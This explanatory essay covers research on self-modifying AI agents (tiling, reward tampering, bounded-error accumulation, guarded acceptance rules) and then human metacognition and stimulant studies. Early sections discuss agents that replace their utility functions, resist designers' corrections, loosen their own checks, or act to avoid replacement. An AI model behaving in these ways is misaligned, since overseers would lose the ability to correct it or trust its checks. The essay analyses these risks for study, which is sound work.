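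Researchers say an agent "tiles" if it can approve successors like itself, as a floor tile repeats. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains the obstacle to tiling as a failure of one kind of trust, which comes from proving that whatever a later agent concludes will be true. Other kinds of trust may be available. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

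The Löbian obstacle thus does not rule out self-improvement. An agent can settle for 99.9% confidence in its successor, although it then needs some good reason for that figure. But even with a complete copy of its own code and flawless logic, A cannot prove that its own way of reasoning is sound.

### Agents with perfect rationality

We can avoid these difficulties by imagining an agent that does not have to search for proofs because it always knows which action has the highest expected utility. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study such agents. At each step t, the agent chooses two things at once:

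aₜ = (what to do in the world, which policy to use next)

A policy is a complete rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent can switch to any policy that has a name in its language, so it has almost unlimited power over itself. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and it values later steps less:

total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a unit of utility ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

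Whether the ability to modify oneself is dangerous depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The designers want it to win games, but a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The command guarantees maximum utility forever by that standard, so this agent types it and then has no reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it predicts events as if its present policy would go on choosing its moves. It expects the same future whether or not it types the command, so it may type it by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the new policy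 will choose its later moves. It foresees that typing the command would make it stop trying to win, so it doesn't type it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless for a realistic agent that starts out perfectly rational. When the agent chooses its next policy, it considers everything that policy would go on to do. If a policy would act badly in any situation that might arise, it has a lower expected utility than the present one, so the agent does not choose it. The next policy must therefore act perfectly too, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

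The changes are harmless but don't help either, because the agent's first policy is already the best possible. Thinking takes no time or resources in the model, so even faster code has no value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had argued earlier that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to change their utility functions will choose not to. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a related result that an optimal agent never modifies itself if it requires a strict gain from doing so. Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that break ties in any way. These theorems describe an agent with no room for improvement, so they cannot support a prediction that it would improve rapidly.

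These models also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, which is the ability the sceptic doubts. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and say that an important next step is a model in which the agent has to learn the consequences of changing itself.

Perfect judgement in this sense can still lead to bad results, because the agent judges every change by its present goals and beliefs. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. Designers often make a learning agent try occasional random actions so that it discovers things it would otherwise miss. A realistic agent may remove this habit because it expects most of these experiments to be useless, and it then loses one way of finding out whether its beliefs are wrong.

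### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps this model but allows the agent to make small mistakes. The agent is an ε-optimiser, meaning that the total discounted utility of its choice at the start may be up to ε below that of the best choice. If ε is 0.01 and the largest possible total is 10, the agent starts within 0.1% of the maximum.

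By step t, the agent may have replaced its policy many times. Tětek and colleagues compare the utility it can then expect with what it could expect by going back to its first policy. On average, it loses at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

To prove the bound, suppose that the agent's changes lose it an amount δ from step t onwards. Discounted to the first step, that loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's choices lose at most ε in total from the first step, so γ^(t−1) × δ cannot be more than ε, and δ cannot be more than ε/γ^(t−1). The agent also cannot lose more than 1/(1−γ), the most it could have had. The bound is therefore the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ).

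The bound grows exponentially. When ε is 0.01, it develops as follows:

| Step t | Largest possible loss if γ = 0.9 (out of 10) | Largest possible loss if γ = 0.99 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.016 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.019 |
| 459 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 918 | 10 | 100 |

With γ at 0.9, the guarantee no longer rules out a total loss for the agent after about 67 steps. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99, this happens after about 918 steps.

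Tětek and colleagues show that an agent really can do this badly. An agent might have two buttons, one that always gives a utility of 1 and one that always gives 0. Each of its policies presses a button and then hands over to the next policy. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the first 66 policies can press the good button and all later ones the worthless button. At the first step, the agent values all the utility it could get from step 67 onwards at slightly less than 0.01, so its plan counts as nearly perfect even though it earns nothing from that step on.

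The agent in this example makes a choice at the start whose bad consequences are too far away to matter to it, rather than a long series of small mistakes. A series of real errors could also use up the allowance, but the theorem does not require one. If we care only about discounted utility, as the agent does, nothing is wrong. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount future utility only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, in which case they do care about step 67.

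The first policy in the example would still work well at step 67. If somebody reinstalled it every 66 steps, the agent would press the good button forever. In general, restoring the original loses at most ε in any situation that the original handles to within ε of the best. Keeping an old version is valuable only if something other than the deteriorated agent decides when to restore it.

#### Why errors of knowledge behave differently

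Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the best action according to what they know, but that have a slightly wrong utility function, misjudge how likely events are, or discount the future too steeply. The possible loss from such errors does not grow with the number of self-modifications.

A perfect optimiser never switches to a policy that it expects to do worse. If its knowledge is slightly wrong, every later version acts perfectly on the same slightly wrong knowledge, so version 1,000 is no further off than version 1. But an imperfect optimiser can choose a successor that is worse by the optimiser's own standards, and that successor may be less careful than the agent that chose it.

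However, an error that does not grow can still be large from the start. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the agent can lose up to 2% of the maximum total. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, the bound is about 17% of the maximum when γ is 0.9, and more than 99% when γ is 0.99. The true worst case is at least half of these bounds. Small errors in predicting the next step add up when the agent plans hundreds of steps ahead, even if it never modifies itself.

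In this model, poor judgement about changes is mostly an error of optimisation, which can grow, rather than an error of knowledge, which is less worrying. Knowledge here covers the agent's goals, its patience and the outside world. What a new policy would do follows from the policy itself, so working it out is part of optimisation. For example, an agent that misjudges how its own new memory code will behave makes an optimisation error.

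#### Limits of the result

The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that they do not expect every such agent to perform this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time, and that nobody else can correct its goals, knowledge or behaviour. Real systems have fewer options, and people can usually restore a backup.

As another simplification, Tětek and colleagues put a strict limit on the size of the errors, whereas a real agent might make very small errors most of the time and a large one occasionally. The agent in the model also does not reason explicitly about ε. Tětek and colleagues suspect that such reasoning might not help, because it would be subject to the same error, but they leave open whether an agent with a more accurate view of its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself.

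### How small risks add up

A simpler calculation does not need discounting or policies. Suppose that each change a system accepts has a probability q of causing lasting harm, independently of the others. The chance of no lasting harm after n changes is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each change has a 1% risk of causing harm, the chance of no harm is 37% after 100 changes and 1% after about 460. To have a 90% chance of no harm after 100 changes, the system has to reduce the risk to about 0.1% per change.

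The system can still improve overall. On average, one of the 100 changes does harm. If the other 99 each improve performance by 1%, they multiply it by about 2.7, so the system would end up better even if the harmful change cut its performance in half. The calculation matters most for harm that later gains cannot make up for, such as losing a safeguard or the ability to notice mistakes.

If the system finds and reverses a proportion d of its harmful changes before they do lasting damage, the risk per change falls from q to q × (1 − d). With q at 1% and d at 90%, the chance of no lasting harm after 100 changes rises from 37% to about 90%. With d at 99%, it rises to about 99%. But the risk still accumulates if the detection rate stays fixed below 100%. With d at 90%, the system can make about ten times as many changes for the same total risk, so after 1,000 changes its chance of no lasting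 harm is back to 37%.

Adding tests helps only if they miss different harmful changes. Two independent tests that each catch 90% of harmful changes together catch 99%. If both miss the same 10%, they still catch only 90%, no matter how often the system runs them.

The assumption of independence can overstate or understate the total risk. If each improved version is a better judge, the risk per change may keep falling. When it starts at 1% and halves with every change, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many changes the system makes. But the risk rises if a harmful change damages the tests themselves. And if the system discovers a fault only after 20 further changes that depend on the faulty one, it may have to give up all 20 to remove it. The case for rapid self-improvement therefore requires a detection rate that starts high and holds up or improves as the system changes.

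### Improvements that make learning harder

A change can also pass a valid check when it is made and still make the system worse at learning later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension. The agent in the paper makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility on the evidence it has. This is a much weaker condition than Schmidhuber's, which covers the rest of the machine's lifetime.

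One example is an agent that learns to sort points on a line into two groups, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch between groups once along the line, and one of degree 9 can switch nine times. The agent may raise the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility. Each increase lets it fit the data at least as well as before, so each looks like an improvement. But a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten points, even labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect fit to ten points doesn't help the agent predict the label of an eleventh.

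Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a set of rules can fit every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree 9, it is 10. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules that an agent could come to use by modifying itself. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because that of the whole collection may still be infinite.

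Some researchers compare mathematical models of self-modifying agents to a coding agent that edits itself until it passes a visible set of tests. The coding agent may add a planner, a memory or a new way to choose which edits to try, and each addition may raise its score. Together, these additions can widen the range of programs it might produce so much that the tests can't reliably distinguish good programs from ones that pass by luck.

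As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two "gates". The agent accepts a change only if both of these conditions hold:

- Its error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is now the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is a margin chosen in advance.
- The new version stays within a fixed collection of rules with a limited VC dimension.

The factor of 2 is there because the test may overestimate the old version's error and underestimate the new version's. With high probability, every change that passes both gates lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same validation data for many changes, provided that nobody used those data to choose the collection or the thresholds.

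This kind of certainty requires a lot of evidence. The gap ε shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Wang and colleagues do not specify the constant in their formula, but if it were 1, an agent with a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 validation examples would have to cut its measured error by more than 20 percentage points to pass the first gate. With a million examples, the required cut would be about 2 points. The acceptance rule also limits how many times the agent can improve. If its true error is 30%, the best available rule has an error of 10% and τ is 1 percentage point, it can accept at most 20 changes. To improve further, it needs a larger collection of rules, and then more data to justify using it.

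The agent must also leave its rule for accepting changes alone. If it can edit that rule, it may have a reason to loosen it, since a looser rule lets through more changes that appear useful. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule impossible to change, having someone outside enforce it, or requiring every new version to preserve the same limit. They acknowledge a regress, because whatever protects the rule needs protecting too, and they do not claim to have solved it.

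There are good reasons not to apply these results too directly to current AI. Large neural networks often learn well even when they are far more flexible than these worst-case theorems allow. The theorems also assume that the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is not true of an agent whose work changes from month to month. The proof that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn uses a utility function that directly rewards flexibility. Agents with other utility functions will not necessarily do the same, though they might if nothing limits them.

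*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same theory to how people correct AI systems. Human feedback, written principles and adversarial testing all depend on the system's ability to learn from a limited number of corrections. A system that has modified itself so much that it has lost this ability may no longer respond properly to correction. If this happened, both people and the system itself would find it hard to repair a mistake in its judgement.

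### When good judgement recommends no change

This suggests that a system with excellent judgement might decide not to modify itself. As Everitt and colleagues report, Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals, because those goals are more likely to be achieved if its future versions share them. In "AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve", the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI considering a more capable successor faces much the same danger that people face from advanced AI, since the successor might not share its goals.

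Suppose that a change would make an agent 0.5% better at achieving its goals but has a 1% chance of destroying those goals. The expected gain is just under 0.5% and the expected loss is 1%, so the agent should refuse, though an agent that overlooked the risk would accept. In this case, better judgement slows self-improvement, at least until the agent finds a way to reduce the risk.

The most direct reply is that many changes pose little threat to an agent's goals. Everitt and colleagues mention changes that save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. These would benefit a real agent, which, unlike their ideal one, has limited time. An agent can also try a risky change on a copy first. If testing cut the risk in the example from 1% to 0.1%, the change would be worth making. Testing a copy is less useful when the harm appears only after months of work, or when the copy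 behaves differently because it is being tested.

Refusing a change can be risky too. An agent that stays the same may lose out to competitors that improve, or its developers may replace it. If it had a 2% chance of being replaced by something with different goals, and a change would prevent this but carry a 1% risk of its own, accepting the change would be safer. The developers may not give it a choice, since they can modify it or train a successor themselves.

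The argument also applies only to agents that have stable goals and try to keep them. As Everitt and colleagues define the terms, a hedonistic agent has an incentive to replace its utility function, and an ignorant agent is indifferent to replacing it. The systems people build may not be realistic agents. Some may modify themselves only because their training rewarded it or because somebody told them to.

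An agent can refuse a dangerous change only if it recognises the danger. If many systems face the same risky change and their estimates of the risk vary, those that underestimate it are the most likely to go ahead. Caution among systems that judge risk well would therefore not prevent self-modification in general, and could leave a larger share of it to systems that are bad at judging the results.

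## How accurately people judge their own learning

The agents in these mathematical models know exactly, or almost exactly, what a change to themselves will do. Real learners have to estimate it, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how accurately they do. A student who replaces rereading with flashcards has changed the way she learns. An experimenter can ask her which method works better for her and then test whether she is right.

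*On the proposed role of metacognition in environment learning* gives the example of a student revising French vocabulary. She looks at "bike" and estimates how likely she is to remember "vélo" in the exam. This estimate, called a judgement of learning, can be wrong because, in Nelson and Narens's account, the meta-level has no direct access to learning. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* explains that the meta-level decides what to do next from a model of how the learning is going. If the student's estimate is wrong, she may spend her evening on the wrong words however hard she works.

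Judging one's own learning more accurately can improve performance. *On the Effectiveness of Self-Paced Learning* (Tullis, 2010) describes an experiment by Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) in which some learners judged their learning only after a delay. Their judgements were more accurate than those of other learners, so they chose to restudy the material they knew least well, and this improved their performance.

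### Calibration, resolution and meta-d′

In a typical experiment, people study a list of items, rate their chance of remembering each one on a scale from 0 to 100, and then take a test. According to *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session*, researchers may also ask people who cannot recall an answer whether they would remember it later, or ask people who have just given an answer how confident they are in it.

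There are two main ways to be accurate. *Metacognitive Monitoring in Reading Comprehension* (2026) defines calibration as the match between confidence and actual performance, and resolution as the ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones by one's confidence. It is possible to have either without the other. Suppose that Ana and Ben each study ten word pairs and later recall five:

| | Confidence in the five pairs later recalled | Confidence in the five pairs later forgotten | Average confidence | Actual recall |
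|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 90% | 70% | 80% | 50% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution, since she cannot tell which words she will remember. Ben is overconfident by 30 percentage points, but his resolution is perfect. If both have time to restudy five pairs, Ben can pick the five he would otherwise forget. Ana has to pick at random, so she will pick two or three of the pairs she would otherwise forget. But Ben may decide that 80% is good enough and not restudy, whereas Ana knows that she needs more work.

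A common measure of resolution is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. It compares each item that the learner remembered with each item that she forgot:

gamma = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

C is the number of comparisons in which the learner was more confident about the item she remembered, and D is the number in which she was more confident about the one she forgot. Ties do not count. Ben's gamma is 1, the maximum. If he had instead given 80% to four remembered words and one forgotten word, and 20% to the rest, C would be 16, D would be 1 and gamma would be 0.88. A gamma of 0 means that confidence does not predict which items the learner will remember.

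Simple measures of resolution tend to mix up skill at the task with skill at judging oneself. The meta-d′ family, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012, tries to separate them. It builds on d′, a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart, such as words she studied and words she did not:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who recognises 76% of the studied words and wrongly "recognises" 14% of the new ones has a d′ of about 1.8. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. If this person's meta-d′ is 0.9, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, so this person's confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with half the ability at the task. Researchers can use this ratio to test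 whether experts judge themselves better than novices do, without crediting the experts for being better at the task.

These measures mostly concern single items or answers. Deciding how to study requires comparing methods, and some of the best-known experiments suggest that people find this much harder.

### Three experiments in which learners preferred the worse method

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, asked 120 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to learn the styles of 12 landscape painters. Each student saw six paintings by each artist, for three seconds each. The six paintings came one after another for half the artists (massed study) and were mixed with other artists' paintings for the rest (spaced or interleaved study). The students then saw new paintings and had to say who had painted each one.

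On the first block of the test, the students identified 61% of the artists whose paintings they had studied in mixed order and 35% of those whose paintings they had studied in a row. Mixing helped 78% of the students. Yet afterwards, 78% told Kornell and Bjork that studying each artist's paintings in a row had helped them learn as much or more. The researchers had also expected that method to work better, because it seems easier to notice what an artist's paintings have in common when they appear together. Mixing had the same advantage when 72 other students each used only one method.

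Mixing might just have helped the students remember the artists' names, so Kornell and Bjork ran another experiment. This time, 80 students only had to say whether a new painting was by an artist they had studied. Mixing still led to better results, with a hit rate of 77%, compared with 67% for massing, and similar false-alarm rates. Of the 72 students who thought one method was better, 64 chose massing.

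Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, studied predictions. Forty students learned 40 Swahili words and their English translations over four rounds of study and testing. There were four groups:

| What happened after a student had recalled a word once | Prediction for a week later | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Kept studying it and being tested on it | 52% | about 80% |
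| Stopped studying it but kept being tested on it | 51% | about 80% |
| Kept studying it but had no more tests on it | 55% | 36% |
| Stopped both | 51% | 33% |

Retrieving the words from memory greatly improved recall, and further study after the first correct answer made almost no difference. Averaged over the four groups, the students predicted that they would recall 52% of the words and actually recalled about 57%, so their overall calibration looks good. But their predictions did not reflect the difference between the kinds of practice, and they did not know which kind would get them to 80%.

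The students in this experiment did not choose a method, and each had experienced only one, so they may have had little basis for comparison. *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning* reports a replication of the main result and a second version in which the same people learned under all the conditions. In the second version, repeated testing and restudying both helped, and the learners were more aware of how the methods compared. Whether learners miss the benefits of testing therefore depends partly on the design, as does whether restudying appears useless.

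The third experiment took place in introductory physics courses at Harvard. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active instruction, and each student attended one class of each kind. Tests showed that students learned more in the active class, but in surveys they reported learning more from the lecture. Almost 150 undergraduates took part, and according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the next semester.

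The survey included statements such as "I enjoyed this lecture", so part of the preference may have come from enjoyment rather than a mistaken belief about learning. However, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar gap for a single statement about learning. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

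Students do not always misjudge active classes. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which medical students tried both active and passive sessions and felt they learned more in the active ones. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of teaching. The subject matter may also explain the difference.

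### Why ease feels like learning

The usual explanation for these mistakes is that learners take ease during study as a sign that they will remember. A student who sees six paintings in a row by the same artist finds the sixth familiar and feels that she has grasped the style. When the paintings are mixed with other artists' work, she has to work to recall what she saw a minute ago, and the effort feels like failure. Robert Bjork calls such conditions "desirable difficulties" because they make learning slower but improve long-term memory.

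This explanation fits a broader theory, which *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs* summarises. People can't directly observe how strong a memory is, so they infer its strength from cues, such as how closely two words are related or even how large the print is. Ease is often a good cue, since people tend to remember easy words better than hard ones. It becomes misleading when the material is made easy by something that will be missing later. For example, the translation seems obvious when a student sees "mashua – boat" on the page, but the exam shows only "mashua". *Testing facilitates the regulation of subsequent study time* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2014) calls this illusion the foresight bias.

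*Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) reports that learners who found a method more effortful tended to think it taught them less, which made them less likely to choose it. Misjudging how much a method teaches them can therefore lead learners to choose a worse one.

Kornell and Bjork's experiment also shows why seeing test results may not correct people's judgement of a study method. The students had taken a test on both kinds of artist and seen the correct answer after every response. But when the researchers asked 28 of them which artists had appeared in a row, they were right for only 55% of the artists they had studied that way, which is close to guessing. They could not match their successes to the methods that had produced them, so they presumably judged the methods by how the study session had felt.

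Feelings may not fully explain why people misjudge their learning, because someone who holds a plausible but false theory of learning can choose the wrong method without any illusion of ease. Kornell and Bjork expected massing to work better before they had any experience of the task, and their students may have started with the same belief. Karpicke and Roediger mention research showing that students tend to stop practising a fact once they can recall it. These students may be right that they know the fact today, but they wrongly assume that they will still know it next week without further practice.

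### When learners' own choices help

Several experiments find that people do better when they make their own study decisions than when somebody else makes them, mostly when the decision is which items to study and for how long. We might expect the opposite if people judged their learning as badly as the experiments above suggest.

Nelson, Dunlosky and colleagues (1994) had people learn Swahili vocabulary and compared ways of choosing which words to restudy. People learned more when a computer chose words based on their own judgements of learning than when it chose the words that most people find hard. Using these judgements also worked about as well as letting most learners choose for themselves. The judgements contained useful information about the individual that was missing from average difficulty.

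Kornell and Metcalfe (2006) found that people learned more when they could control what they restudied. According to Kornell and Bjork (2007), when these learners could restudy half of a list, they picked the words they had not learned yet. When they could choose only from words they had just failed to recall, and so had no hope of mastering the whole list, they picked the easiest. This is sensible because a nearly learned word needs only a little more work.

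In *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time to a Region of Proximal Learning*, Metcalfe and Kornell (2003) found that people who could study as they liked began with the easiest items and spent most of their time on those of medium difficulty. When the researchers controlled the study time, people performed best if most of it was spent on the medium items. People improved quickly on the easy items but soon levelled off, while they kept improving on the medium items with more study.

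Tullis and Benjamin (2011), in *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, tested whether controlling the pace of study helps people learn when total study time is equal. In the first experiment, which Tullis describes in his thesis, 148 students worked in 74 pairs. One member of each pair chose how long to study each of 80 words. The other saw the same words in the same order for the same total time, but at a constant rate. The students who set their own pace were better at telling studied words from new ones, averaging 1.73 on a measure similar to d′, compared with 1.51 for their partners.

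A second experiment, with 234 students, added a group for whom a computer gave more time to the words that people generally find harder. This group did worst, with an average score of 0.99, compared with 1.48 for the self-paced students and 1.27 for those with a constant rate. In case the changing pace was distracting the students, Tullis made it less variable for half the group, but this did not significantly improve their results. As in the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, general difficulty was a poor substitute for what the individual knew.

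But self-pacing clearly helped only the students who spent more time on harder words, who made up 65 of the 152 self-paced students across both experiments. They averaged 1.77 against 1.32 for their partners, while the other self-paced students averaged 1.53 against 1.45. Tullis notes that nobody assigned the students to a strategy, so some other difference, such as general ability, could explain the result. He found no sign that the less successful students were less motivated. They may have been unable to tell which words would be hard to recognise, or they may have used a bad strategy.

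*The efficacy of self-paced study in multitrial learning* (2015) reports a more modest advantage for self-pacing. English speakers learned Dutch words either at their own pace or at one of four fixed rates, with equal total time. Self-pacing worked better than three of the fixed rates but not the fourth, which showed each pair 12 times for two seconds each time. A well-chosen fixed schedule can therefore work as well as self-pacing, but someone has to find that schedule first.

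People may also understand spacing better than the painting experiment suggests. Cohen, Yan and colleagues (2013) point out that people in early studies rated their learning higher after massed repetition, but in more recent studies, people who could choose when to restudy tended to choose later. They may have done so because they appreciated the benefits of spacing, or because later sessions were closer to the final test and they wanted to see the material shortly before it.

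In *Metacognitive Control and the Spacing Effect*, Son (2010) let adults and children choose whether to study each word pair again immediately or after a delay, then overruled a third of their choices. Spacing helped the adults when they had chosen it but not when Son imposed it. An adult who had barely taken in a pair, for example, may have had good reason to see it again immediately. A method that is better on average is not necessarily better for every item, and learners may know something about the exceptions.

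Together, these experiments suggest that people are fairly good at judging which items they know and much worse at judging which methods work. A learner who fails to recall a word has clear, immediate evidence that she doesn't know it. To judge a method, she has to compare results across many items, often after a week or more, and remember which method she used for each. Choosing a change to one's own way of learning is much more like judging a method than judging whether one knows an item.

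### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour and asked them how well they thought they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile (better than 12% of participants) but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Many people take this to mean, roughly, that only weak learners misjudge themselves and able ones can trust their judgement.

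Kruger and Dunning argued that the weakest participants had a double burden. Writing a grammatical sentence takes much the same skills as recognising one. People who lack those skills make mistakes, and "their incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it" (quoted in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware*).

The critics mostly accept the pattern but dispute this explanation. Suppose people had no insight into their own performance and everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by about 53 percentile points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23. A graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the weak performers judged themselves as skilfully as the strong ones.

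Chance in test scores adds to the problem through regression to the mean. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their self-estimates then look inflated, though they may reflect their usual ability. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, focus on the limits of the scale. Someone with a score near zero has almost no room to underestimate it, so her errors will mostly be overestimates.

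*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) tried to separate the explanations by measuring skill on one set of trials and errors in self-estimation on another, so that the same lucky or unlucky score did not count twice. The Dunning–Kruger pattern remained, with a correlation between skill and overestimation of −0.57 when people compared themselves with others and −0.43 when they estimated their own scores. But differences in performance accounted for almost all of the pattern, and differences in metacognition had a negligible influence or slightly reduced it. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) also raises doubts about the standard method of comparing people grouped into quarters by performance, and finds little evidence for the effect in creativity.

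*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of the original studies, along with later work, as evidence against regression as a full explanation. In one of the original studies, Kruger and Dunning showed participants other people's answers. The best performers then raised their estimates of their own rank, but the worst did not correct theirs. In the other, a short lesson in logic helped weak performers recognise how badly they had done. Regression alone doesn't predict either result.

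Whichever side is right about the cause, people with low scores tend to overestimate themselves, which matters if they have to decide whether they need help. It is still unclear whether people judge themselves more accurately as they become more skilled. The 2022 results suggest that they often don't, and that able people look accurate partly because a flattering guess is closer to the truth for them.

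Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan's *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014) combines 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) in areas from academic work to sport. The average correlation between people's assessments of their ability and their measured performance was 0.29. If both follow a bell curve, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating performs better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was higher when people judged a specific ability instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored.

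### Whether feedback and training help

More testing is one of the most promising ways to improve people's judgement of their own learning, because a test removes the support that makes studying feel easy. In Soderstrom and Bjork's experiments, learners who had taken a test were better at deciding how to spend their later study time. Retrieving material during a test also strengthens memory, but Karpicke and Roediger suspect that students who test themselves usually do so only to find out what they don't know.

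Experience with a method can also help people judge it. Deslauriers and colleagues write that students can discover the value of active classes on their own over a semester, but may learn less in the early weeks while they still distrust the method. They therefore discuss how teachers can improve students' response from the start. This is useful when a teacher already knows which method works, but a learner who invents her own method has no teacher who knows whether it works.

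Practice with more feedback does not reliably make people better judges, as the painting experiment showed. The kind of feedback seems to matter. *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old's Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned school classes to six computer sessions. Some children received feedback on their performance and others on their judgements of their own certainty. Only feedback on the judgements made the children better at monitoring uncertainty. The benefit was small and appeared in one type of statistical analysis but not another. This feedback did not improve their memory.

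## How well people choose changes to their minds, tools and products

A student who switches from rereading to flashcards uses the same brain in a different way. But if she takes a stimulant to study, she changes how her brain works for a few hours, which is about as close as most people come to self-modification. She then has to use the altered brain to judge whether the drug helped.

### Stimulants and the feeling of working well

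Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, tested how well people can judge whether a drug has improved their performance. They gave 46 healthy adults aged 21 to 30 a 20 mg dose of the drug, sold as Adderall, in some sessions and an identical-looking placebo in others, without telling them which. The participants took tests of memory, self-control, creativity and intelligence, and answered practice questions for the American college entrance exam, for a total of 13 measures. After all the tests except the exam questions, they rated the pill's effect on their performance from 1 to 100, where 50 meant no effect and 75 meant it helped somewhat.

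The drug had no statistically significant effect on average performance on any of the 13 measures. For example, participants recalled 4.6 of 25 words on the drug and 4.5 on the placebo, and they answered slightly fewer maths questions correctly on the drug. Yet they rated the drug 55 on average and the placebo 50. The trial was large enough that it would very probably have detected a medium-sized benefit, but it could have missed a small one.

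The average misjudgement was small, since five points is a fifth of the way from "no effect" to "somewhat improved". But people who felt more helped by the drug did not perform better on it (the correlation between felt and measured improvement was −0.06). This may be partly because the drug does almost nothing for anyone, in which case the differences between people's results are mostly luck and even an excellent judge could not predict them.

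The drug may have really helped some participants. Those who had scored below the median beforehand did better with it on word recall, a hidden-figures puzzle and a reasoning test, while the others tended to do worse. This may be because people think best with a moderate level of dopamine, so a drug that raises it helps those who have too little and harms those who already have enough. The evidence is weak because Ilieva and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. If the pattern is real, a student can't learn much about how the drug will affect her from a friend who recommends it.

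A drug can also distort the judgement people use to evaluate it. Ilieva and colleagues cite a 1964 trial in which people took a calculus test after either amphetamine or a placebo. Both groups overestimated their performance, the amphetamine group by more. Later trials suggest that stimulants improve mood more than thinking. Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, gave 36 people various doses of Ritalin. They found no difference on any test, but people reported greater wellbeing on the highest dose than on the placebo. *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, a pilot study of 13 students, reports large effects on mood and small, mixed effects on thinking.

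Some trials find more benefit. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, methylphenidate modestly improved men's memory of what they had learned the day before, and caffeine improved sustained attention. Ilieva and colleagues tested memory after about two hours, so they could have missed a benefit that appears the next day.

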